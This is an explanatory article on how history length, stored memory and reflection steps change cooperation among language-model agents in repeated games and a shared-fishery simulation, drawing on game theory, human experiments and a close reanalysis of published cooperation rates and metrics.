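# How memory, history length and reflection change the outcomes of multi-agent language-model experiments

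## What agents remember and what the experiments measure

A multi-agent language-model experiment puts two or more AI agents into a game or a small simulated economy and records how they treat one another. Each agent is a language model, a program that continues the text it receives. Ordinary software describes the situation to the model, prompts it for a decision and carries the decision out. The games mostly come from economics, where researchers use them to study cooperation among people. Some researchers run them on language models as a cheap substitute for human subjects. Others want to know how AI agents will behave once they negotiate or share resources on someone's behalf.

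Designers of multi-agent experiments choose how many earlier rounds the agents see, whether they keep notes, and whether they reason before they act. These choices can determine the result. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of visible rounds in games of up to 500 rounds. Under the same rules and payoffs, the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its decisions when it could see two past rounds and in 20.6% when it could see eighty.

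### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Liu and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 200 each | Player 1 gets 0, Player 2 gets 300 |
| **Player 1 defects** | Player 1 gets 300, Player 2 gets 0 | 100 each |

A player who cooperates gives up 100 points, and the partner gains 200. Defecting therefore earns a player 100 points more whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect get 100 each, instead of the 200 each they would get by cooperating. A game with this structure is called a social dilemma. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) give the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (300 here), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (200), P is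 the punishment for mutual defection (100) and S is the "sucker's payoff" (0).

In the repeated version, the same two players meet every round and learn each result, so a player who defects in one round may lose the partner's cooperation in later ones. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) state in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* that the repeated game also requires T + S to be less than 2R. Otherwise two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every round. Here T + S is 300 and 2R is 400, so the condition holds.

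Payoffs vary between studies. Singh and colleagues use the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) from the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980. With those payoffs, a single defection lowers the pair's joint total by a sixth, from 6 to 5, while in the table above it lowers the total by a quarter, from 400 to 300. A 70% cooperation rate may therefore mean different things in different studies.

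The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In Liu and colleagues' version, each of three players has 1 point and either keeps it or puts it into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally among all three players, whether or not they contributed. Each contributed point returns only half a point to its owner, so a player who keeps it (a free-rider) ends with 0.5 points more than they would by contributing, whatever the other two do. But each player ends with 1.5 points if all three contribute, compared with 1 point if none do.

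Unlike both of those games, a shared renewable resource gives the players a stock they can destroy. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim around this idea. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. From a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the first month leaves 40 tons, which grow back to 80, and the second leaves 20, which grow back to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake.

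### Everything an agent "remembers" is text

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) describes language models as "inherently stateless". Training sets a model's internal numbers, and playing a game does not change them. For each decision, the software sends the model a text, called the prompt, and the model returns a reply but retains nothing from the exchange. A chat assistant can seem to recall what its user wrote ten minutes ago because the surrounding software saved the words and sent them again. Similarly, an agent in round 60 of a game can use what happened in round 59 only if the prompt includes it.

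The example below shows this for an invented agent about to play round 8 of the prisoner's dilemma, in the format used by Liu and colleagues. A0 means cooperate, A1 means defect, and the number after the arrow is the agent's own payoff.

```
Past rounds' results:
R4: You=A1, P2=A0 → 300
R5: You=A0, P2=A1 → 0
R6: You=A1, P2=A0 → 300
R7: You=A0, P2=A1 → 0
```

The rest of their prompt contains the rules, the current round number, a 99% chance of another round, and the instruction to maximise total payoff in the long run, followed by a request for brief reasoning and an action.

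The agent in the example sees four rounds, in which it appears to have defected first, in round 4. With one more line of history, it would see that its partner had already defected in round 3.

### Three settings and the choices inside them

Experimenters have three main ways of giving an agent a past.

*History length* is the number of most recent rounds whose moves and payoffs appear in the prompt, which is four in the example. At a history length of zero, the agent may know from its instructions that the game repeats, but it has no evidence about its partner and no moves to reciprocate.

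A *persistent store* is text or records that the software keeps outside the prompt and carries across rounds, partners or sessions, such as notes, a running summary or a searchable database. This material affects a decision only when the software copies some of it into a prompt, so every store has a rule for what to save and another for what to retrieve.

A *reflection step* is a separate call to the model, or a required passage of text, in which the agent interprets past events before or between its actions. It overlaps with *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before giving its decision. If the software saves the text from either, the agent will later read its own interpretation of events alongside the events themselves or in place of them. Otherwise, the text can affect only the current decision.

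Memory, history length and reflection are hard to separate in practice, usually because of how the history is formatted. Singh and colleagues supply earlier rounds as a sequence of chat messages, whereas Liu and colleagues compile them into a list. Goodyear and colleagues compared these two styles directly. Their "full-chat" format keeps the agent's earlier replies in the prompt, including its reasoning, while their "summarised" format drops the replies and lists the results round by round. Lengthening the history in a full-chat design therefore also gives the agent more of its old reasoning to reread. The meaning of "summary" also varies between studies. In this one it means a complete list of rounds without the agent's replies, which many people would call verbatim. Elsewhere it can mean a sentence or two, such as "the partner has mostly been reliable", which doesn't let a reader recover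 the moves.

Experiments also differ in whose moves the record includes and how it reports the results. Goodyear and colleagues tested both, with 18 copies of GPT-4o choosing routes through a congested road network for 40 rounds. One version of the network has a shortcut that tempts every driver, although each driver's travel cost is 360 if all 18 take it and would be 300 if they split evenly between the two ordinary roads. With the full chat, everyone's choices and raw payoffs in the prompt, an average of 4.7 agents took the shortcut. Switching to the round-by-round list raised the average to 10.9. Hiding the other drivers' choices then raised it to 15.9, and replacing payoffs with "regret" (how much more the best route would have earned) raised it to 17.7. The standard errors range from about 1 to 3 agents, so the last increase could be noise, but the overall rise from 4.7 to 17.7 is far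 too large to be. Goodyear and colleagues describe this as movement towards equilibrium, the outcome in which no player gains by switching alone, but in this network that outcome is worse for every driver than an even split between the ordinary roads.

Two further choices have had less attention. The first is whether an agent that meets several partners gets a separate record for each or one pooled record. In a pooled record with no names, one partner's defection becomes evidence against the next. The second is the order in which the rounds are listed. The sample histories that Goodyear and colleagues print run from oldest to newest, which puts the latest round closest to the request for a decision. Reversing the order would present the same facts but put the latest round farthest from the request. Whether that changes behaviour needs testing, and a methods section should at least state the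 order.

A model may be unable to use a fact even when it is in the prompt. Fontana and colleagues tested for this by asking their models questions during play, such as which action a player had taken in round 5. With the final prompt, the models answered most kinds of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time. Llama 2 was markedly worse at counting actions and points with an earlier prompt, which had the same log of moves but left out the players' running point totals. Without this check, an experimenter may mistake a model's arithmetic errors for a social attitude.

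### Measuring what happens between two players

The most common measure is the *cooperation rate*, the number of cooperative decisions divided by the total number of decisions. It leaves out a lot of information. The two ten-round records below are invented, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The first pair is the one from the history block above.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
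|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feuding pair, Player 1 | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| Feuding pair, Player 2 | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C | C |
| One-sided pair, Player 1 | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| One-sided pair, Player 2 | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |

Each pair cooperates in 15 of 20 decisions (75%) and earns 3,500 points in total. With these payoffs, each act of cooperation lowers the cooperating player's score by 100 points and raises the other player's by 200. This adds 100 points to the joint total, so the total provides no information beyond the cooperation rate. Distinguishing the pairs requires measures of how each player acted toward the other.

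**Retaliation** = P(defect after partner defected) − P(defect after partner cooperated)

In the feuding pair, Player 1's partner defected in rounds 3, 5 and 7. Player 1 defected in the next round after the first two of these and cooperated after the third, so it defected 2 times out of 3. The partner cooperated in rounds 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and Player 1 cooperated in the next round every time, so it defected 0 times out of 6. The partner's move in round 10 is excluded because no round follows it. Player 1's retaliation score is therefore 0.67 − 0 = 0.67. In the one-sided pair, Player 1 never defected and scores 0. Player 2 has no score because its partner never defected.

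Singh and colleagues count only how often a player defects right after the partner does. An agent that always defects therefore looks like a perfect retaliator, even though it isn't responding to anything. Subtracting the second term lowers its score to 0. Fontana and colleagues track two similar terms separately, calling them "retaliatory" and "troublemaking" (the tendency to defect unprovoked).

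**Forgiveness** = P(cooperate after partner defected)

Singh and colleagues define it this way, and it equals 1 minus the first term of retaliation. The feuding Player 1 scores 0.33 and the one-sided Player 1 scores 1.

Both formulas use only the previous round, which is a real weakness in research on memory. An agent might cooperate until its partner defects and then defect for the rest of the game. Suppose its partner defects once, in round 2 of 10, and cooperates in every other round. The agent defects after that one defection (1 out of 1), but also after 7 of the partner's 8 acts of cooperation, so its retaliation score is only 1 − 0.875 = 0.125, even though it never forgives the defection. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 in this situation, with a partner that defects once and then cooperates, and Goodyear and colleagues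 cite the paper as having found GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving". Fontana and colleagues address the problem by including in their forgiveness score the rounds in which a partner has gone back to cooperating and the player still defects. Reporting the two terms of retaliation separately would also reveal the grudge, with no extra work.

**Exploitation** = (own total payoff − partner's total payoff) ÷ number of rounds

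In the feuding pair, Player 2 earns 1,900 points and Player 1 earns 1,600, a gap of 30 points a round. In the one-sided pair, Player 2 earns 2,500 and Player 1 earns 1,000, a gap of 150 points a round.

| | Cooperation rate | Joint points | Retaliation by Player 1 | Forgiveness by Player 1 | Exploitation by Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feuding pair | 75% | 3,500 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 30 |
| One-sided pair | 75% | 3,500 | 0 | 1 | 150 |

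Players can take advantage of each other and still finish with a small gap between their scores. In the feuding pair, one player or the other defected on a cooperating partner in five of the ten rounds, but the gains nearly cancelled out.

### Measuring what happens to a shared resource

Fishing agents choose tonnages and have no cooperative move to count, so Piatti and colleagues measure what happens to the stock. *Survival time* is the number of months, out of the run's 12, that the stock stays above the collapse level of 5. *Survival rate* is the share of runs that reach month 12. *Efficiency* compares the group's total catch with the largest sustainable one, which is 12 × 50 = 600 tons for the lake; a group that takes all 100 tons in the first month scores 16.7%. *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total catches, so 1 means equal shares. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues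 (2025) kept these measures when they repeated the work in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*.

*Over-use* is meant to capture greedy decisions. It is the share of individual catches, across all agents and all months survived, that exceed the sustainability threshold. This threshold is the most that the whole group can take in a month without lowering next month's stock. Because the stock doubles, the threshold is half of what is in the lake.

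The printed formula for over-use compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the entire group. It therefore gives a score of zero to the five fishers who ruined their lake at 12 tons each, because none of them ever took more than half the stock. Dividing the threshold by the number of agents, so that each catch is compared with an equal share, gives the same five a score of 100%. The published figures do not seem to follow the printed formula. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents emptied the resource in the first month of every run, when at most one agent in five can have taken more than half of it. Their over-use should therefore be 20% or less, but the reported figure is 38.7%. The code may count the amounts that agents asked for, or use some other threshold. Until someone checks it, over-use is safest for comparing runs of the same code, and survival time is better for comparing different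 studies.

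## What game theory and human experiments predict about longer memory

Research by biologists and economists on the repeated prisoner's dilemma strongly supports two expectations about self-interested players. They need some memory to sustain cooperation, and remembering more does not increase their payoff against a partner who looks back only one round. Researchers disagree about whether cooperation rises or falls as memory grows further, in large part because their models assume different rules for how players choose a move based on what they remember.

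### Why reciprocity needs some memory

In the prisoner's dilemma from the table above, if neither player can see past rounds, a defection can't change what the partner does later. Defecting then gains 100 points without reducing later payoffs, so a player who cares only about payoff always defects. As *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* explains, players who remember nothing can only use unconditional strategies, such as cooperating at a fixed rate. A language model may still cooperate out of a general disposition, as Gemini agents did in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* by Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), although those agents could see each neighbour's current move.

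Remembering one round can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose each player cooperates as long as both cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. With a 99% chance of another round, the game lasts 100 rounds on average. A player who always cooperates can expect 100 × 200 = 20,000 points. A player who defects in round 1 gets 300 points and then 100 in each later round. There are 99 later rounds on average, so the expected total is 10,200. With these payoffs, cooperating is at least as good whenever the chance of another round is 50% or more.

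This is one case of the folk theorem, a general result in game theory. If a game is likely enough to continue, self-interested players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than they could guarantee for themselves. Here a player can guarantee 100 points a round by always defecting. The players could therefore sustain permanent cooperation, which gives each of them 200, or take turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average of 150. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

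The theorem shows which outcomes players can sustain, but not which one they will reach. Liu and colleagues obtained cooperation rates of 92% and 21% from one model at two history lengths, and both rates are compatible with players pursuing their own payoff. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent has reasoned badly, and a high rate is weak evidence that it cares about its partner.

### No payoff advantage over a one-round partner

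Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against an opponent who conditions only on the last round. For any long-memory strategy the player might use, some one-round strategy gives both players exactly the same scores as the long-memory strategy would. The proof applies to a game that repeats indefinitely, with players who care about their long-run average score.

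The forgetful player, X, chooses its move with probabilities that depend only on the last round. The other player, Y, may also respond to older rounds. Their scores depend only on how often each of the four combinations of moves occurs. Because X ignores older rounds, only Y's average behaviour after each possible last round affects their scores.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the last round was mutual cooperation, and Y always cooperates if the older record is clean and 40% of the time if it isn't. If the older record is clean in three quarters of these cases, Y cooperates 85% of the time overall (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4). A player who remembered only the last round and cooperated with probability 85% after mutual cooperation would do equally well, provided that its probabilities after the other three kinds of last round were averaged in the same way.

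The theorem suggests a test for agents. An agent plays a scripted partner that uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. No strategy can average more than 200 points a round against this partner in the long run, and the agent can reach that average by always cooperating. If its score falls when the experimenter raises the history length from 1 to 80 rounds, the longer history has made it play worse.

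Exploitation doesn't require a long memory either. Press and Dyson constructed strategies that remember only the previous round and still force an unequal split. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one of them cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Whatever the partner does, this strategy's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the partner's. A partner who adjusts to raise its own score ends up cooperating fully and averages 1.91 points a round, while the extorting player averages 3.73.

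The result is less informative about self-play with long histories, because each copy of the model can respond to the other's old moves. It also compares strategies that are already in place, whereas an agent that doesn't yet know what kind of partner it has may need many rounds to find out. In a game of limited length, what it learns can raise its score.

### The case for longer memory

Most of the evidence in favour of longer memory comes from evolutionary models. Each simulated player has a strategy, higher-earning strategies spread through the population, and new ones appear at random. Researchers record how much the population cooperates. In *Effects of Increasing the Number of Players and Memory Size*, Hauert and Schuster (1997) ran early simulations of this kind with memories longer than one round. Hishiki and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reciprocal strategies sustain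 cooperation across a range of memory sizes.

Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, worked out why remembering more rounds can help. Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection, the first copies it back, and the retaliation continues. Hilbe and colleagues therefore looked for strategies that keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, return to it after a mistake, and punish a defector for several rounds. They proved that every strategy with these properties is equivalent to one they call "all-or-none". An all-or-none player with a memory of *n* rounds cooperates only if the two players' moves matched in every one of those rounds.

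Suppose two such players have *n* = 2 and one defects by accident in round 10. Their moves in that round differ, so both defect in rounds 11 and 12, while they still remember round 10. By round 13 they remember only rounds 11 and 12, when they acted alike, so both cooperate again.

Deliberate defection leads to the same punishment. Suppose a player who cooperates gives up *c* and the partner gains *b*. A defector keeps *c* once but then loses *n* rounds of mutual cooperation, each worth *b* − *c*, and so gains nothing overall if *b*/*c* is at least (*n* + 1)/*n*. That threshold is 2 with one round of memory, 1.5 with two, and about 1.01 with 80. Longer memory can therefore stabilise cooperation in games where cooperating brings only a small net benefit.

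One remembered round is just enough for cooperation in the three games described earlier, if mistakes are very rare. In the prisoner's dilemma of Liu and colleagues, *b* is 200 and *c* is 100, so the ratio is exactly 2, which is the two-player threshold for a one-round memory. Hilbe and colleagues also give a more general condition, in which *n* must be at least the one-round gain from defecting on cooperators divided by the loss per round when everyone defects. This minimum is 1 for both Axelrod's payoffs and the three-player public goods game. With a 1% error rate, the two-player threshold for a one-round memory rises to 2.04, so a second remembered round is useful in Liu and colleagues' game. Nothing in the theory suggests that agents need 20 or 80 rounds to cooperate in these games.

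Hilbe and colleagues checked their reasoning by comparing all 65,536 deterministic two-round strategies at that 1% error rate. Eleven were equilibria that sustained cooperation, and all eleven were equivalent to all-or-none strategies or delayed versions of them. Those that punished for two rounds cooperated about 95% of the time when playing against copies of themselves, compared with 97% for those that punished for one, because each mistake led to an extra round of defection. In simulated populations, cooperation rose sharply once *b*/*c* passed 1.5 if players remembered two rounds, but players who remembered one round needed a ratio above 2 to cooperate substantially. The benefit of extra memory largely disappeared when players knew how often each side had cooperated but not in which rounds.

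Punishment can also be much milder. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies players who count their partner's defections in the last *n* rounds. Such a player can sustain full cooperation at any memory length by always cooperating when the count is zero and lowering its probability of cooperating by at least *c*/(*nb*) for each defection. A defection saves the partner *c*, but a reduction of *c*/(*nb*) in the partner's chance of receiving *b* in each of the next *n* rounds adds up to an expected loss of *c*.

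With *b* = 200 and *c* = 100, a player who remembers two rounds must cut its cooperation rate to 75% after one defection. A player who remembers 80 rounds can keep its rate at 99.4%, because the penalty lasts longer and so can be lighter in each round.

Glynatsi and colleagues also compared how many of the possible strategies support stable cooperation with how many support stable defection. The balance shifts towards cooperation as memory grows, and they credit Stewart and Plotkin with a similar result from 2016. If new strategies appear at random, a population with longer memory will come across cooperative ones more often. In their simulations, longer memory raised cooperation, though much less when players could only count how often the other player had cooperated in the rounds they remembered.

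This argument is hard to apply to language models. A model's responses to history come from its training and its prompt, and are hardly a random draw from all possible strategies. When an experimenter raises the history length from 2 to 80, no selection process removes the responses that do badly. The evolutionary results show that good long-memory rules exist, but not that an agent will follow one.

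In some models, "memory" means something other than history length. In *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tit-for-tat loses its dominance because players sometimes forget a partner's last move. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, memory covers the past payoffs that players consult when they consider changing strategy, and perfect memory produced more cooperation. Neither finding helps in choosing whether to show an agent 2 rounds of history or 80.

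### The case for limited memory

Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel argued in 2012 that limited memory can be better for cooperation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues describe their 2021 paper, *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, as simulations of networks with indirect reciprocity, where players respond to how someone has treated others. Intermediate memory lengths favoured cooperation in this setting. Hishiki and colleagues call the mechanism a "punishment trap", in which accumulated records of past defections keep players retaliating against each other.

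Ma and colleagues tested the question on people. They divided 368 students at Beijing Normal University into 46 groups of eight and randomly re-paired the students within each group every round. The pairings were anonymous, so students couldn't use their own memories of how a particular partner had acted. Instead, the screen showed them how the pair had acted in their last zero, one, two, three or four meetings, depending on the group. Over 150 rounds, any two students in a group met about 21 times. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are Liu and colleagues' payoffs divided by 100.

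Cooperation started at about 50% in every condition and then dipped. It kept falling, to about 10%, when students saw no history, but recovered and finished above 50% when they saw one to four meetings. Average cooperation over the last 70 rounds was highest, at about 60%, among students who saw two meetings. This was significantly higher than among students who saw none or four, but Ma and colleagues report no significant difference from those who saw one or three. The experiment is strong evidence that some memory is better than none, but weaker evidence that two meetings is the best amount.

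Individual decisions suggest why the benefit might level off. Ma and colleagues classed 70–80% of the students as conditional cooperators, who cooperated if their partner had mostly cooperated. A longer record without defections made students less likely to stop cooperating. However, remembering a defection reduced cooperation more than remembering an act of cooperation raised it, and after an unbroken run of defections, students who could see more than one past meeting found it harder to restart cooperation. Most pairs drifted towards either steady cooperation or steady defection, so the 60% average combines these two outcomes.

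To explain the peak, Ma and colleagues fitted a model in which both effects grow with memory. If the partner cooperated in every visible meeting, the modelled chance of cooperating rises from 70% with one meeting to 91% with two and 99% with four, so this effect can grow little after that. If the partner defected in half of the visible meetings, the chance falls from about 80% with two meetings to 76% with four. The model matches the observed averages well, but it has two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only four non-zero memory lengths. Its equilibrium is also unstable beyond about ten visible meetings, so it can't be used to predict the result for a history length of 80.

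*Three is a crowd in iterated prisoner's dilemmas* (2012), another human experiment, found that people's choices depended on the previous round, with no significant effect of earlier rounds. Participants played repeatedly in groups of two to five, and cooperation in pairs rose above 80% after an initial decline. If people mostly react to the last round, showing them more history should change little. The students in Ma and colleagues' experiment may have relied on older meetings because they changed partners every round and could judge them only by what the screen showed, but neither experiment tests this.

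### How the decision rule can reverse the effect

The following illustration uses invented agents. A partner tries to cooperate in every round but defects by accident 1% of the time, and never retaliates. The agent sees either the last 2 rounds or the last 80, and follows one of two rules:

- **Zero tolerance:** defect if any visible round contains a defection by the partner.
- **20% tolerance:** defect if the partner defected in more than 20% of the visible rounds.

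| | 2 visible rounds | 80 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the visible history is clean | 98% | 45% |
| Agent's cooperation rate, zero tolerance | 98% | 45% |
| Agent's cooperation rate, 20% tolerance | 98% | Almost 100% |
| Does one slip trigger retaliation under 20% tolerance? | Yes | No |
| Cooperative rounds needed to recover from a history full of defections, zero tolerance | 2 | 80 |
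| Cooperative rounds needed to recover from a history full of defections, 20% tolerance | 2 | 64 |

If each round has a 99% chance of being clean, the chance of a clean history is 0.99² = 0.98 for two rounds and 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.45 for eighty. A zero-tolerance agent cooperates only when the history is clean, so the longer history cuts its cooperation by more than half. Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated less with a longer history, though other rules could also explain this.

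The effect reverses under 20% tolerance. With a two-round history, one slip is 50% of the visible rounds and triggers retaliation. One slip in an 80-round history is only 1.25%, and the partner would need 17 to cross the limit, which almost never happens at a 1% error rate. But the longer history also makes the agent slow to notice that a partner has reformed. If all 80 visible rounds were defections, the agent keeps punishing the partner until it has cooperated 64 times, which brings the visible defections down to 16.

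The two rules are identical for histories of one to four rounds, because even one defection in four exceeds 20%, and they first differ at five rounds. An experiment that stops at four rounds, as Ma and colleagues' did, can't distinguish them, and its results could be a poor guide to what happens at 80 rounds.

Suppose both players in self-play follow zero tolerance and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates, the first then retaliates in turn, and both keep defecting because each always sees recent defections by the other. Cooperation collapses after the first mistake whether they see 2 rounds or 80, so an experimenter who compared late rounds could wrongly conclude that history length has no effect. If both players have 20% tolerance, cooperation also collapses when they see 2 rounds, but when they see 80 they ignore the mistake and keep cooperating.

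The retaliation score is misleading here too, just as it understated the grudge of an agent that never forgives. Against the patient partner, a zero-tolerance agent scores 0.99 when it can see 2 rounds of history but only 0.45 when it can see 80, because with the longer history it also defects after 55% of the partner's cooperative moves.

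## Choosing how many past rounds agents see

In theory, a longer history can raise cooperation or destroy it, depending on how players use what they remember, so only experiments can show its effect on language models. Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at nine history lengths from 0 to 80 rounds. Their main experiments used self-play, in which all agents are copies of one model, and every agent wrote brief reasoning before choosing. They ran each combination of model, game and history length three times, for 500 rounds each time.

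Two of the four games were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game described earlier. In the third, the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. For example, a player who claims 4 against a partner who claims 5 earns 6 points. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the fourth, the trust game, two players get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, while a player who defects on a cooperator can get 20.

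The table gives the average cooperation rate (%) for some of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
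| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 34.8 |

Cooperation was higher with two visible rounds than with none in all 28 combinations, as expected from the theory of reciprocity. Long histories often undid much of this gain, but rarely all of it. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation was below its zero-history level in only five combinations.

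The history length at which cooperation declines varies by model and game. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 84.9% with three visible rounds to 36.2% with five. GPT-OSS-120B still cooperated almost always with five visible rounds in the trust game and ten in the traveler's dilemma, but its cooperation collapsed in both games with longer histories. A researcher who tested only 2 and 10 rounds would find GPT-OSS-20B's collapse in the prisoner's dilemma but miss GPT-OSS-120B's in the traveler's dilemma.

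### How many combinations decline

Liu and colleagues class 18 of the 28 combinations as "memory cursed" and the other 10 as "memory immune". They define immunity as cooperation of at least 95% at all history lengths, and say the cursed group shows severe, monotonic decay. Their appendix doesn't fully support either description.

The 95% rule can't apply at a history length of zero, because only Llama-3.3-70B in the traveler's dilemma would pass. It can't apply at one round either, because Llama-4-Scout-17B counts as immune in the traveler's dilemma despite a cooperation rate of 0.4% at that length. Even if the rule applies only from two rounds upwards, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B breaks it in the trust game, falling to 94.1% with three visible rounds and 90.2% with ten before recovering to 99.2% with twenty. Liu and colleagues still class it as immune, which is reasonable because it ends where it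 began, but a strict reading of the rule would give 19 cursed combinations and 9 immune ones.

In the trust game, Mistral-7B cooperated in 37.8% of decisions when it saw two past rounds and 34.8% when it saw eighty. It counts as cursed because its cooperation rate never came near 95%, even though the rate fell by only three points.

A count based on the size of the fall is easier to interpret. All 18 cursed combinations cooperated less with 80 visible rounds than with two, and in 15 of them cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points. The other three all involve Mistral-7B, whose cooperation fell by 11.6 points in the prisoner's dilemma, 8.6 in the traveler's dilemma and 3.0 in the trust game. "Large declines in 15 of 28 combinations" is therefore a safer summary than 18, and is still more than half. Cooperation also doesn't always fall with each increase in visible history. For example,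 Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in the traveler's dilemma rose from 51.2% to 68.6% between 10 and 20 rounds.

These counts give equal weight to the four games and seven models that Liu and colleagues chose, and a different choice could easily change the counts. They therefore don't estimate how often memory would hurt cooperation among language-model agents in general. In the prisoner's dilemma, only two of the seven models are in the cursed class.

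### Models that never saw a defection

In many of the combinations described as "immune", the agents had almost no defections to remember, so the label doesn't show that they remembered defections and cooperated anyway. Five of the seven models cooperated in essentially every decision in the prisoner's dilemma at every history length from 1 to 80. With two players, 500 rounds and three runs, a cooperation rate of 100.0% allows at most one or two defections in 3,000 decisions. Showing such an agent 80 rounds instead of two mostly gives it a longer record of mutual cooperation.

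This is partly because no noise was injected. With Hilbe and colleagues' 1% error rate, every strategy eventually faces a defection. Liu and colleagues describe no such errors in their games, so defections appear only when a model chooses them, and a pair that starts well may never show whether it would retaliate. With 1% noise, most 80-round histories would contain at least one error, and the five perfect records might look quite different.

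An experimenter can test whether long histories are harmless to a model's cooperation by replacing one cooperative move with a defection partway through a run and recording what follows. This is worth doing even when the model has cooperated perfectly in one game. GPT-OSS-120B did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but its cooperation fell from 92.7% to 7.3% in the trust game, so its perfect record didn't show that long histories are harmless to it.

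### Payoffs and what counts as cooperation

Differences in payoffs might explain why the four games gave such different results. Hilbe and colleagues' condition implies that the higher the ratio of gain to loss in the table below, the more rounds of punishment it takes to make defection unprofitable.

| Game | Gain from one defection | Loss per round of mutual defection | Ratio | Models classed as cursed |
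|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 5 of 7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 of 7 |
| Public goods | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 of 7 |
| Trust game | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 6 of 7 |

The trust game has the highest ratio and the most cursed models, but the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game have the same ratio and very different results. The third player in the public goods game may matter, since one free-rider gives two others a reason to retaliate. Models may also have learned the standard advice about the prisoner's dilemma, which is by far the most written-about of these games. The sweep can't distinguish these explanations, because the games differ in several ways at once.

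The traveler's dilemma has the worst results relative to expectation, partly because of how cooperation is defined. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate there fell from 88.9% with two visible rounds to 8.0% with eighty, one of the largest drops in the study. But its average payoff fell by less than a fifth, from 4.85 to 3.97, because the agents had mostly moved from claiming 5 to claiming about 4. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate dropped similarly, but its payoff fell from 4.77 to 2.43, close to the 2 points that players get from the lowest claims. The cooperation rate doesn't distinguish between these two outcomes, so studies of games with more than two actions should also report payoffs.

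The published payoffs need checking too. Under the printed prisoner's dilemma rules, a pair's average payoff per round must equal 100 points plus one point for each percentage point of cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 47.4% of the time with no history, so its average should be about 147 points, but the reported average is 121. The other models' averages with no history are also too low for their cooperation rates, except for Gemma-3-12B, which hardly cooperated. All the reported averages with no history roughly fit a game in which a round with one defector pays the pair a total of 200 points, not the printed 300. Either the code used different payoffs or the averages contain an error.

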